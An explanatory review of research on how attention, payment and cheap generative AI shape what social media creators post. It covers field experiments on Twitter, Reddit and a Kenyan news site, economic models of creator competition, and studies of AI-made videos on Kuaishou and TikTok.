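The first two terms fall if people lose interest in the platform. The third falls if people imitate what they see and now see less toxicity. If everyone adjusts to their feed at the same rate, most of the drop came from lost interest, especially among the users who had been most drawn to toxic posts. But if people were completely malleable, the whole effect would come from imitation. The split therefore depends on how malleable people are assumed to be, which is the question in dispute. The experiment also concerns sharing, which takes less effort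 than writing a post.

### More attention, more posts

Several field experiments have changed the attention people get on real platforms. Most measured only how much people posted.

The largest experiment took place on Twitter in September 2021. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, report on 4.9 million users. For two weeks, Twitter boosted a third of them by multiplying the predicted engagement score of all their tweets by 16, which moved the tweets up other people's feeds. Those users could see the extra likes, replies and retweets but not the cause.

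In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users posted 0.66 (1.7%) more tweets than the others, who averaged 38. They also spent about 1% more time on Twitter.

The boost helped some users far more than others. Boosted users received 724 reactions on average during the experiment, against 269 for the rest, but the median was 8 in both groups. Multiplying scores by 16 did little for people with few followers. Many users may therefore not have responded to the boost because it brought them hardly any extra reactions.

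Mummalaneni and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating each user's response to one additional reaction. The average response was 0.042 more tweets, but for half of users it was 0.009 or less. Dividing the extra tweets by the extra reactions gives a much lower figure, 0.0015, because accounts that gained thousands of reactions weigh heavily. By any of these estimates, a typical person barely changes how much they post, though a small minority respond strongly. The 1% of users whose time on the platform responded most tended to have older accounts and more followers but to visit less regularly.

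Earlier results were mixed. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite two smaller experiments, by Restivo and van de Rijt (2014) and Gallus and colleagues (2020), in which peer recognition had no significant effect on activity. In a large Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues (2016), 10% more feedback led people to create 0.7% more posts.

The effects look much bigger in *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023), which uses data on two billion Reddit posts. People whose post "went viral" produced 183% more posts per day over the next month than people whose post didn't. On TikTok the figure was 190%. The definition of "viral" is broad, since on Reddit it covers any post in the top fifth for upvotes, the site's version of likes. The first 20 upvotes raised output substantially, but the next 200 added little.

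These figures compare people who had a hit with people who didn't, so something else may also have changed for the successful ones. Srinivasan also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Bots added either three or six AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts, and he tracked about 90,000 people for a week. Three comments led to 15% more posts, but six had no effect on average, apparently because other users noticed, voted the comments down and accused the accounts of being bots. Well-received comments raised output and badly received ones lowered it, but this split came after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the random comparison.

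*How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* describes a Reddit experiment that looked at what people wrote. Researchers randomly and anonymously gave Gold Awards, a badge that users can give each other's posts, to posts by 905 users. Recipients went on to post more often and at greater length, especially if they were new. Their later posts also resembled their own awarded posts more closely. Because the awards were random, they didn't indicate which posts were better. People repeated what had been rewarded, which is learning in the sense used here. The experiment didn't measure outrage or hostility, but it does show a reward changing the content of posts as well as their number.

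### What payment changes

The clearest evidence that people change their content comes from changes in pay. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a Kenyan news site whose freelance writers chose their own topics and earned 100 shillings, a little under a dollar, per published article. In September 2017 the site randomly moved 74 writers to pay per click for five months, kept 72 on the old contract, and let another 71 choose between the two.

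The new contract paid nothing for an article with fewer than 400 views, and beyond that it paid more as views rose. The site set the rates so that, based on past traffic, writers could expect to earn the same as before.

| Outcome | Average on pay per article | Change under pay per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 |
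| Earnings per day (shillings) | 62 | −30 |
| Minutes spent on an article (writers' own reports) | 31 | +8 |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 points |
| Share of articles about national news | 38% | +19 points |
| Positive words per headline | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Editors' quality rating (1 to 5) | 2.7 | no significant change |

Writers published 74% fewer articles but spent more time on each, and readers clicked far more. In editors' judgment, the extra time didn't improve accuracy, depth or style. Instead, writers shifted from local news to national politics, and the body text of their articles became more negative in tone.

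Because output fell so much, the site didn't get more political articles. By a rough calculation from the table, a writer on the old contract would publish about 22 political articles and 40 others in 100 days, while a writer paid per click would publish about 11 political articles and 5 others. Politics became the majority of what writers published because articles on other topics fell even more.

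Balbuzanov and colleagues compared each writer with the same writer's earlier work, so the shift can't be due only to a different set of people writing. Views per article jumped as soon as the contract changed, but writers became no better at predicting how many views an article would get. They probably already knew that politics drew readers but had no reason to write about it before. Selection also contributed to the shift, because writers who had mostly covered politics or national news cut their output less than others. Writers who disliked risk cut their output most, while those who enjoyed risk hardly changed theirs.

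Some of the results need discounting. Kenya held a presidential election in August 2017 and a rerun that October, so political stories were unusually popular. Editors also rejected articles that duplicated others, and writers on the old contract moved away from politics during the experiment, perhaps because writers paid per click had already covered those stories. That shift would widen the gap between the groups.

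The finding on toxicity (rude or hateful language) is the weakest. Balbuzanov and colleagues report an 83% rise from a very low level, but it disappears in two of their three robustness checks. The rise was also just as large among the writers who could choose their contract, although only 31% of them chose pay per click. If pay per click were the cause, the rise in that group should have been much smaller.

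Evidence from the big platforms is less clear-cut because researchers have had to rely on rule changes. In early 2017, advertisers boycotted YouTube over extremist and hateful videos, and the company began withholding advertising from a wider range of material, a practice known as demonetisation. Rasskazova (2026), in *Content demonetisation and creators' participation*, found that affected creators' weekly uploads fell by 10%. Between March and October, 3.3% of the creators in the sample stopped altogether. If the rate was similar among affected creators, departures explain at most about a third of the drop, and the rest came from people who stayed but uploaded less.

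YouTube later raised the requirements for its partner programme and removed existing members who fell short. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) compared German creators just below the new subscriber minimum with those just above it, who should have been alike in most other ways. Those who lost their place uploaded less often, and their videos were of lower quality and less varied. The researchers doubt that lost income explains all of this, because the differences between types of creator fit better with hurt over lost status or weaker attachment to YouTube. YouTube is now raising its thresholds again, but existing partners are exempt, according to PPC Land's *YouTube doubles monetization thresholds and adds a rolling Shorts test*, so the same comparison won't be possible.

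ZEW's *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon* summarises a study of 2.8 million items on Patreon, where fans pay creators by subscription. During the 2017 boycott, some creators and audiences shifted towards Patreon, and toxicity there increased. In data from YouTube alone, this shift would look like a fall in supply.

More advertising money can push creators towards popular topics or away from them. Sun and Zhu (2013), cited by Abou El-Komboz and colleagues, found that bloggers turned to more popular topics and improved the quality of their content after they began to share in advertising revenue. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, found the opposite on YouTube, where a new tool made it easier to put several ad breaks in one video from November 2015. Among more than 15,000 German creators, the opportunity to show more ads reduced the production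 of mainstream videos by about 20 percentage points, in favour of niche subjects. Kerkhof's explanation is that competition for the mainstream audience gives creators a reason to look for viewers elsewhere.

In May 2023, TikTok began paying eligible creators in the United States and other countries for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compares random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the change. The number of long videos rose from 39 to 103, while the fraction of conspiracy videos remained stable. Creators seem to have responded to the payments by making longer videos, without moving towards conspiracy theories. There was no comparison group, so other trends may have contributed to the rise in long videos.

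No one appears to have published a comparable causal study of X's revenue sharing. This gap is serious because X currently pays for engagement from subscribers, which is closer to paying for replies than most schemes come.

### From ordinary users to people who post for income

The Twitter and Reddit studies mostly cover people who aren't paid to post. Creators who depend on income from posting probably respond less to an additional like, because they have usually had plenty of attention and feedback already. Srinivasan found that additional attention has less effect after the first few upvotes, and Brady and colleagues found weaker learning among people with long histories of feedback. But money doesn't lose its value so quickly, and creators who live on it have more reason to study their statistics and adjust what they post.

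*The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) found that among controversial YouTube creators, toxic comments were associated with higher engagement but less monetisation, which was identified from links and keywords. Some creators with very toxic comment sections still earned money in many ways. The data don't establish whether hostility puts sponsors off or whether creators with fewer sponsors care less about hostility. Either way, a creator who sells sponsorships may have a reason to avoid fights that someone paid per reply would welcome.

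Payment also changes who takes part. In a study of online reviews by Khern-am-nuai and colleagues (2018), described by Abou El-Komboz and colleagues, new reviewers joined after a platform began to pay, while existing reviewers became less active. How unpaid users respond to likes may therefore be a poor guide to what happens on a platform after it introduces pay, because different people are posting.

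The Kenyan writers are the closest match to people who post for income, but they worked for one site, whose editors could reject articles. Their large drop in output may also depend on how long an article took to write. The site estimated that 27% of past articles would have earned nothing under pay per click, so writers risked spending half an hour on an article for no pay. A writer who can generate a draft in a minute risks much less time on each article and would have less reason to publish fewer of them.

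## What does economic theory predict when creators compete and generation is almost free?

Generative models let every writer produce a draft in a minute. The effect of everyone speeding up at once is hard to measure in a field experiment because there is no comparison group left. Economists use mathematical models to study such questions.

Researchers use these models to look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody could do better by changing only their own. Suppose a market has ten coffee stalls and one tea stall, and the tea seller earns more than the others. Some coffee sellers will switch to tea until both drinks pay the same. Nobody has to plan this, and the outcome needn't be good for anyone. Some situations have no equilibrium, because every combination of choices gives someone a reason to change.

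### Quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who compete for one place in a viewer's feed in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Both raise engagement, but quality makes the post better for the viewer and tricks, such as a misleading headline, make it worse. Tricks take less effort than quality to produce the same engagement. The platform picks the post with the highest engagement, excluding any that the viewer would reject because it would leave them worse off than doing something else. The chosen creator receives a prize of 1, and every creator's effort is subtracted from their payoff, whether or not they are chosen.

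In the simplest version,

engagement = quality + tricks

viewer's benefit = baseline + quality − tricks ÷ tolerance

creator's cost = quality + k × tricks

The baseline is what a post made with no effort is worth to the viewer, and k, which is less than 1, is the cost of a unit of tricks.

Suppose the baseline and the tolerance are both 1. A creator can use one unit of tricks before the viewer's benefit falls to zero. To use 1.5 units, they must add 0.5 units of quality, and to use 2 units, they must add 1. Creators add no more quality than they need to, because tricks gain the same engagement with less effort. So the posts with the most quality also have the most tricks. If viewers differ in tolerance, this holds among the posts aimed at each group but not necessarily across all posts.

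Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Twitter survey data that Milli and colleagues collected. They measured tricks by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support. Likes are a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger drew likes regardless of quality.

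Surprisingly, making tricks more expensive in the model can lower the quality of what people see. If one of two competing creators always spent the same amount on a post, the other could spend slightly more and win every time, so in equilibrium both vary their spending unpredictably. Neither spends more than the prize of 1, and their spending is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever tricks cost.

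If tricks are free, all of that money goes on quality, but otherwise some of it goes on tricks. Suppose k, the cost of a unit of tricks, is 0.5. The first 0.5 buys the one unit of tricks that viewers will tolerate in an effortless post. After that, each unit of quality costs 1.5 in total, because the creator adds another unit of tricks with it.

The equilibrium formulas give these averages for the post the viewer sees:

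| How the platform chooses | Quality | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, k = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may benefit from publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then put less effort into working out how to game them and more into quality. The last column gives a reason to doubt that this would help viewers. Quality is much higher when tricks take no effort, but viewers don't benefit because creators add quality only to make viewers tolerate more tricks. In this example, viewers are slightly better off when tricks take a lot of effort.

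Random recommendation does well here because it gives creators no reason to use tricks, and an effortless post is still worth something. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always serves viewers worse than random choice if all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks and the baseline value of an effortless post is positive. If that value is zero or negative, viewers get no benefit from either method. With two groups of viewers, either method can come out ahead. In an example about video that people keep watching after they have stopped enjoying it, engagement ranking can beat random choice when the groups are fairly alike and lose to it when they are very different. The finding that engagement ranking is worse than random choice therefore holds only for some audiences.

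A varied audience can even reduce engagement. If viewers fall into a hundred groups with very different tolerances, a creator can realistically win only about one group, so it isn't worth spending much more than a hundredth of the full prize on quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case like this in which ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality would. But a platform can't observe quality directly and would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking users.

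This model doesn't include generative AI, but we can use it to work out the effect of cheaper production. Suppose tricks are already free and a new tool halves the cost of quality. Under engagement ranking, average quality doubles from 0.67 to 1.33, but tricks rise by the same amount and viewers still get no benefit. Under quality ranking, their benefit rises from 1.67 to 2.33. So whether viewers gain from cheaper production depends on what the platform rewards.

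All of this assumes viewers can judge a post before they spend time on it. If they discover the trick only after clicking, creators have less need to make up for it with quality, and the link between trickery and quality weakens.

### When a free model over-produces some topics

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, studies variety rather than quality. In the model, all posts on a topic are equally good, but some topics have too many posts and others too few.

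Creators have the same spread of tastes as the audience. Each can make one post by hand, on their preferred topic, at a cost c. They can instead use a generative model for free, but the topic is then drawn at random from what the model tends to produce. The result depends on how topics are distributed in the audience's tastes (p), the posts on the platform (q), and the model's output (g).

Engagement on a topic y is p(y)^α × q(y)^(1−α), where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of posts on a topic raises engagement there by only about 41%, because viewers have limited time. Dividing by the number of posts gives the engagement per post, (p(y)/q(y))^α. The platform keeps a share γ of the revenue, so a post earns its creator

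(1 − γ) × (p(y)/q(y))^α

Now suppose there are two topics, the audience divides equally between them, and the model puts 90% of its output into one. That is, p = (0.5, 0.5), g = (0.9, 0.1) and α = 0.5. If everyone uses the model, then q is the same as g, and a post earns:

- on the crowded topic, √(0.5/0.9) = 0.745, times (1−γ)
- on the scarce topic, √(0.5/0.1) = 2.236, times (1−γ)

Someone who uses the model doesn't know which topic they will get, so they expect (0.9 × 0.745 + 0.1 × 2.236)(1−γ) = 0.894(1−γ). Total engagement is √(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1), which is also 0.894. The maximum is 1, which a platform reaches only when its mix of posts matches the audience's tastes exactly. Although no post is bad, over-production of one topic has reduced this platform's engagement by about 11%.

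It also makes handmade work worthwhile in some cases. A handmade post on the scarce topic earns 2.236(1−γ) minus its cost, while a model post earns an average of 0.894(1−γ). Working by hand on that topic is therefore more profitable than using the model if it costs less than 1.342(1−γ). On the crowded topic it is never more profitable, because even before costs a handmade post earns less than a random one from the model.

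Creators won't all move to the scarce topic, because each new post on it lowers what the others earn. If manual work costs (1−γ), as in Chaimanowong's examples, creators stop switching when a post on the scarce topic earns 1.875(1−γ). That leaves 0.875(1−γ) after costs, which equals the expected earnings of a model post at that point. Only about 5% of creators then work by hand. The scarce topic's share of posts has risen from 10% to 14% and engagement from 0.894 to 0.922, so competition has recovered about a quarter of the lost engagement.

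Creators as a group gain from this. Before the model existed, they earned (1−γ) per post and spent all of it on production, while now they make a profit of 0.875(1−γ). The platform and its audience lose, and so does anyone who makes posts on the crowded topic by hand because they can't or won't use the model. Such a post now earns 0.764(1−γ), which is less than it costs to make.

Chaimanowong proves that the mismatch can't disappear as long as the model's output differs from the audience's tastes. He calls this mismatch "AI slop", a narrower use of the term than usual.

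The mismatch depends mainly on the assumption that creators can't steer the generative model. If they could request the scarce topic with no extra effort, they would do so until both topics were equally rewarding, and the mismatch would vanish. Chaimanowong recognises this and says his "topics" are really variants within a single request, such as the breed, pose and background in pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Creators could write more specific prompts, but he argues that at some point this takes effort too. His economic model therefore applies best to details that creators don't bother to specify. It is a poor guide to whether they will make posts about politics or gardening, because they can choose between those with one word.

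### A bonus that needs no AI detector

The platform in this example wants more handmade posts on the scarce topic, but it can't tell which posts people made by hand. Chaimanowong proposes that it pay a fixed bonus for every post whose revenue reaches a set threshold. Posts on scarce topics earn the most, and the model seldom makes them, so a high-earning post is more likely than others to be handmade. The threshold also keeps the platform from paying for spam that nobody looks at.

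Keep the two topics and suppose the platform takes 85% of revenue, as in one of Chaimanowong's examples. The most profitable bonus is about 0.09 per post, which is 60% of the manual cost of 0.15. With total revenue per viewer measured against a maximum of 1, the outcomes are:

| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Creators working by hand | 5% | 20% |
| Posts on the scarce topic | 14% | 28% |
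| Engagement | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Platform's profit | 0.783 | 0.803 |

Because the platform can't identify AI posts, nearly three in ten bonuses go to people who used the model and happened to get a post on the scarce topic. The scheme still works because making a post on that topic by hand guarantees the bonus, while using the model gives only a one in ten chance of it.

The gain in profit is small, and it depends on the platform taking an unusually large cut. Chaimanowong puts typical commissions at 30% to 45%. If the platform in this example kept 45% and manual work still cost (1−γ), the most profitable bonus would be zero, because the platform would earn too little from the extra engagement to recover the cost of a bonus. By the paper's profit formula, the break-even commission in this example is about 64%. A platform with a typical commission might still support handmade work for reasons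 other than profit.

The case for a bonus also weakens as models improve. Suppose the commission is back at 85% and the model puts 15% of its output into the scarce topic instead of 10%. Without a bonus, everyone then uses the model, but a bonus is still worth paying. If that share rises to 20%, the platform makes more money by paying no bonus and letting everyone use the model.

If the bonus is much larger than necessary, so many creators move into the scarce topic that its posts earn less than the threshold. Creators then lose the bonus and leave, which pushes earnings back above the threshold and draws them in again. The equations have no equilibrium in that case, though Chaimanowong argues that the problem would be milder on a real platform, where revenue varies by chance from post to post.

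In his simulations, the bonus also had a longer-term benefit. He used a real generator of the kind used for images, but trained it on simple numerical data, with two groups of consumers whose tastes centred on −2 and +2. In each of ten rounds, he trained a new generator on the content from the round before. Without a bonus, the content drifted until most of it was near 0, which suited hardly any consumers. This is a case of model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models are trained on the output of earlier ones. The best bonus scheme he tried kept both groups supplied and raised total profit over the ten rounds by about 8%. But the platform in these simulations took 90% of revenue, and the bonus was larger than what creators would ordinarily have earned from a post.

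The weakest part of the argument is the claim that high revenue identifies a neglected topic. This is true in a model where all posts on a topic are equally good. On a real platform, a post can also earn a lot because it is better than others, its author is famous, or it makes people furious, and a revenue threshold would reward all of these posts. The Kenyan site's pay-per-click contract also had a threshold, and its writers turned towards national politics.

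### Who switches to the model, and does the market settle?

All of Chaimanowong's creators face the same cost, so the topic determines who works by hand. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, let costs differ. Each creator receives a share of the audience's attention in proportion to how much they produce, adjusted for quality. AI output is free, but how good it is depends on how much people have made by hand:

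AI output = a × (total human output)^b

Here a measures how efficiently the model uses its training data, and b, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly it improves with more data.

When there is only one topic and AI learns quickly enough, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs use AI and the rest work by hand. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, the share who use AI approaches 100%, because each creator gets too little attention to justify manual work.

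In simulations, a stronger AI lowered total human output, but the people who still worked by hand each produced more and were better off because much of their competition had left. Yao and colleagues present this as good news for skilled creators, and it is good for those who remain, but the average among them rises partly because less efficient creators have dropped out.

Another simulation treated AI as a separate competitor across five topics of different popularity. People concentrated on the popular topics when AI was weak and moved towards niche ones once it became strong enough. The reason differs from Chaimanowong's, where the generator has a fixed bias. In this model, AI is strongest wherever people have already produced a lot. In both models, manual work survives where AI supplies little. Kerkhof's finding about German YouTubers and niche subjects is consistent with this, though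 it did not involve AI.

With several topics and a free choice of method, there may be no equilibrium. Yao and colleagues construct a case with two creators:

1. Anna starts using AI, and Ben, who works by hand, puts in less effort because of the extra competition.
2. With less of Ben's work to learn from, the AI gets worse, so Anna goes back to manual work.
3. Ben now finds it worthwhile to use AI himself, which hurts Anna's results.
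4. Anna changes her strategy again, Ben gives up AI, and the cycle starts over.

This cycle depends on AI getting worse as soon as someone produces less. A model trained on decades of archived material wouldn't get worse right away, so any real cycle would be far slower. It might be faster for subjects like news, where an AI tool has to look up what others have just published.

Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, find similar instability when AI lets creators build on each other's work, which tempts them to leave the effort to others. Two common ways of sharing attention, giving it all to the best post or dividing it in proportion to quality, can then leave the market without an equilibrium. They propose setting a maximum share for each creator in advance and giving the creator more of it as their quality rises, regardless of how rivals do. This guarantees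 an equilibrium, but the platform has to measure quality and choose the shares, and they prove that finding the best ones is computationally hard.

### Attention as payment

In the models so far, the platform follows a fixed rule and creators respond. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, ask what rule an advertising-funded platform would choose if it took creators' responses into account.

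The platform can use a viewer's attention to show either an advertisement, which earns money now, or a post, which gives the post's creator a reason to work harder. Better posts make viewers willing to watch more, which leaves room for more advertisements. Each viewer cares about one category of content and can avoid the rest of the feed only by leaving the platform.

Suppose gardening fans make up a quarter of a platform's audience, they all value good gardening videos about equally, and a creator's satisfaction grows with the square root of the attention they receive. If the platform knows everyone's abilities and tastes, the formulas of Chen and colleagues give this result:

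| Gardening creator's ability, relative to the minimum | Who sees the videos |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Nobody |
| 1 to 2 | All gardening fans |
| 3 | All gardening fans, and 42% of everyone else |
| 4 or more | Everyone |

The platform drops the weakest creators because motivating them would take more attention than their work is worth. It also shows the best gardening videos to people with no interest in gardening. Those people get nothing from the videos, but the extra reach makes the creator work harder, which benefits gardening fans. When the platform can't observe people's abilities and tastes as well, it becomes more selective, and small categories may disappear.

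People may therefore see posts they don't want because the platform is rewarding the creators with attention, even if it hasn't mistaken an angry reply for interest. Chen and colleagues also consider a platform that can pay creators money. Under a mild condition, it stops increasing the reach of creators above a certain ability and pays them instead. They predict that platforms that earn more per advertisement will rely more on payments and recommend fewer irrelevant posts.

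However, the model is of little use for studying a flood of AI content, because it assumes no fixed limit on viewers' attention. A million extra posts wouldn't take viewers away from anyone. If AI raised everyone's ability, more creators would pass the minimum and more of them would reach people outside their category. In the models of Yao and colleagues and of Chaimanowong, extra posts reduce what existing ones earn, which is a more natural assumption when generation is almost free.

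### Where outrage would have to come in

None of these models by itself predicts more outrage. In their first example, Immorlica and colleagues use offensive language as the trick and measure engagement by retweets. But they assume that offensive language raises engagement with little effort and that viewers dislike it, and they use nearly identical equations for their example of hard-to-stop video. The headline experiments support the first assumption, though the effect was modest. The second is only partly right, because the Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed objected mainly to attacks on their own side. For a reader who enjoys attacks on the other party, such hostility would count as quality in this model, and a creator could add more of it without having to offset it.

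In Chen and colleagues' model, a topic with a large and keen audience would also reach uninterested viewers, whether it was partisan commentary or gardening.

In Chaimanowong's equations, the reward for a hostile post depends on how readily the AI model writes such posts. If it writes them readily, there will be many of them and each will earn less. But suppose hostile commentary is the scarce topic in the two-topic example because developers have trained the model to refuse most requests for it. If half the audience still wants it, each hostile post earns three times as much as a post on the crowded topic. The refusals would reduce the amount of hostile content but raise the reward for writing it by hand, and some people would do so unless it cost them more than 1.342(1−γ) per post.

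## What do people make with generative models to win recommendations?

Some of the economic models predict that a large increase in easily made posts will lower what each one earns. Something close to this has happened on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Researchers could study it there because Kuaishou knows which videos people made with its own AI tool.

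### More videos for the same views

In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Kuaishou's Local Life channel, a section for local services. The company introduced its AI video tool there in early 2024. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35% of active creators used the tool, and about 30% of the channel's videos came from it.

To see how the tool affects output, the researchers selected creators who first used it between 18 and 30 March 2025 and posted at least one AI video in April or May. They tried to match each one with a creator who had never used the tool but worked in the same city and content category and had similar numbers of followers, uploads and views beforehand. They found matches for 2,497 of the 10,763 new AI users.

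Over April and May, the AI users typically posted four more videos than their counterparts. Using a regression, Shi and colleagues estimated the increase at about 74%. Yet the two groups got similar total views, whether the researchers counted completed views or "valid" ones, which last at least seven seconds or to the end of a shorter video. If output rises by 74% and total views stay the same, the average video gets about 43% fewer views.

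The study didn't measure how much work the tool saves, so it's unclear whether this is worth it for the creator. The AI users kept making some videos by hand, though fewer than their counterparts did, and these still brought in a substantial part of their views. The study therefore doesn't show that a creator could switch entirely to AI and keep the same audience.

The creators in the pairs also averaged only about 15 followers and had posted eight or nine videos in the previous 60 days, most of them in the last two weeks, so many had probably just started. The AI users had uploaded slightly more in those two weeks, 7.2 videos against 6.0, which may explain a little of their later lead. We can infer little from this result about large professional accounts.

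Viewers liked the AI videos less. Shi and colleagues compared 47,288 pairs of viewings, matched by the viewer's age, sex, city and past viewing, and by the creator's record. The rate of valid views was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos, and the rate of completed views was 2.7 points lower. Length is unlikely to explain the lower completion rate, because AI videos in the sample averaged 21 seconds and the others 41 seconds, and shorter videos should be easier to finish. But the matching left mostly occasional viewers, who had watched less than a twentieth as much of the channel as people in the full sample, so regular viewers may react differently.

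The biggest weakness is that only videos made with Kuaishou's tool count as AI videos. The "human" group contains everything else, including videos made with other AI tools. Shi and colleagues checked this by running a commercial detector on a small sample, and it flagged 69% of 114 videos from Kuaishou's tool and 24% of 339 supposedly human ones as AI-generated.

The second figure isn't very reassuring, though they take it to be. If the detector never mistakes a human video for an AI one, and catches videos from other tools as often as those from Kuaishou's, then about 35% of the "human" group would be AI videos (24.2 ÷ 69.3). If it wrongly flags one human video in ten, the share is still about 24%. The study therefore compares videos from Kuaishou's tool with a mixture of human videos and AI videos from other tools. If viewers dislike all AI videos equally, the true gap is larger than 7.6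 points. If other tools make better videos, part of the gap is due to Kuaishou's tool rather than AI in general.

### How Kuaishou's ranking responded

The recommender also showed AI videos to fewer people. Among 178,854 matched pairs of videos, the AI video typically got 59 fewer showings in its first 31 days, and its showings stopped about two days sooner. The regression suggests that AI videos got roughly a sixth as many showings as comparable videos.

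Shi and colleagues then looked at daily figures for the whole year. When the number of AI videos rose, the median new AI video got fewer showings over the following days, and a larger share of new AI videos got ten showings or fewer. They found no such pattern for other videos. The exposure of AI videos relative to human ones also fell as AI videos became relatively more numerous, even when viewers' relative preference for them stayed the same, and it rose when viewers liked them more.

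The researchers conclude that the ranking limits the exposure of AI videos as their supply grows. It probably has that effect, but not necessarily through a rule about AI. As more people take up the tool, the additional videos may be worse, or so alike that they compete for the same viewers. A ranking based only on predicted watching would then show each of them less. The researchers used a Granger test, a statistical test that checks whether past changes in supply help predict later exposure but doesn't establish what caused the change.

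Viewers overall watched about as much of each video when the supply of AI videos was high as when it was low. This is a fairly demanding test, because by April and May 2025 there were 55 to 70 AI videos for every 100 other videos.

The recommender's design also somewhat affected how many AI videos people saw. Kuaishou ran two systems that chose from the same videos, one based on the reactions of its users in general and the other on each person's own reactions. Among 4,735 matched pairs of users, the share of AI videos in what people saw was about two percentage points lower under the first system. This is probably because a system that pools reactions can stop showing a video to everyone once many people have skipped it, while an individual system has to wait for each person to skip something similar.

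Four of the study's authors work at Kuaishou, which promotes the AI tool and runs the ranking. The finding that viewers prefer other videos is more credible because it is awkward for the company. The study also finds that Kuaishou's ranking keeps the problem under control, which is convenient for the company, and outsiders don't have the data to repeat the analysis. The study doesn't cover hostility, which is presumably rare in videos about local services.

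### How much of a feed is AI-made?

On other platforms, outsiders have to identify AI posts by eye or with a detector. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and classified 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop. The same test on YouTube's short videos gave 104 out of 500 (21%).

Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content distributed to collect views or sway opinion, but it counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-effort compilations with clearly AI-written scripts and AI voices. This method would include a carefully made AI animation and leave out a careless video made without AI, so the 59% is better read as a measure of conspicuous AI use.

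It also comes from a single account. TikTok adjusts its feed to what the user does, so watching a few early AI videos to the end could bring in many more. The margin of error may therefore be larger than the four points or so expected from a random sample of 500 videos shown to new users. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* also notes that Kapwing sells video-editing tools and has a commercial interest in human-made content.

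Kapwing's second count is more informative because it shows where AI videos are concentrated. Its staff looked at 10,742 videos on the pages of popular tags in 20 categories. AI slop made up 57% of videos in the children's category, and about a third in science and education, health, and history. In fitness, music and fashion, it made up less than 2%. On the tag #cartoonkids, only three of 100 videos were human-made. These differences are too large to be explained by disagreement over the definition of AI slop.

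A newer count covers far more posts, but its source raises a similar problem. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that AI Vision, a tool from GPTZero, has scanned 43 million social media posts since mid-July and flagged over 18% of them as AI. On LinkedIn, it flagged 42%. GPTZero sells AI detection, and its tool's errors affect these percentages.

| Count | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
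| Shi and colleagues | Local Life videos on Kuaishou, June 2024 to May 2025 | about 30% |
| Kapwing | First 500 videos on one new TikTok account | 59% |
| Kapwing | First 500 short videos on one new YouTube account | 21% |
| Kapwing | TikTok videos on popular children's tags | 57% |
| Kapwing | TikTok videos on popular fashion tags | 1.3% |
| Cui | Posts scanned on several platforms since July 2026 | over 18% |
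| Cui | LinkedIn posts scanned since July 2026 | 42% |

Independent auditors have been more cautious. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by the foundation-funded research group AI Forensics, examined AI images on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. It used search results instead of feeds because people who engage with AI images are shown more of them. In TikTok's results for neutral words such as "history", over 80% of the AI images (not of all results) came from accounts that use AI to mass-produce posts. No independent audit seems to have measured how much of an ordinary person's TikTok feed is AI-made, so there is no solid figure to compare with the 59%.

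### From shrimp-sized payments to a small industry

In 2024, sentimental or bizarre pictures were among the main things people made with generative models to win recommendations, and each post earned a small amount. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, found that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for AI images, and that they learned how to do this work from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram.

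One of these teachers, Gyan Abhishek, showed viewers a page with 112,000 followers that posted almost nothing but AI images of starving people and natural disasters. Pointing to a picture of an emaciated old man covered in bugs, he said that Indian audiences are emotional, so they like, comment on and share images like this. He said Facebook's bonus scheme paid $100 for 1,000 likes. He guessed that one image with 700 likes had earned $100, though at that rate it would have earned $70.

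He also recommended a page of houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and mushrooms. Its visitors came mainly from the United States, where advertisers pay more per view. The higher rate gives someone in a poorer country a reason to make posts for people in a richer one, whatever the subject.

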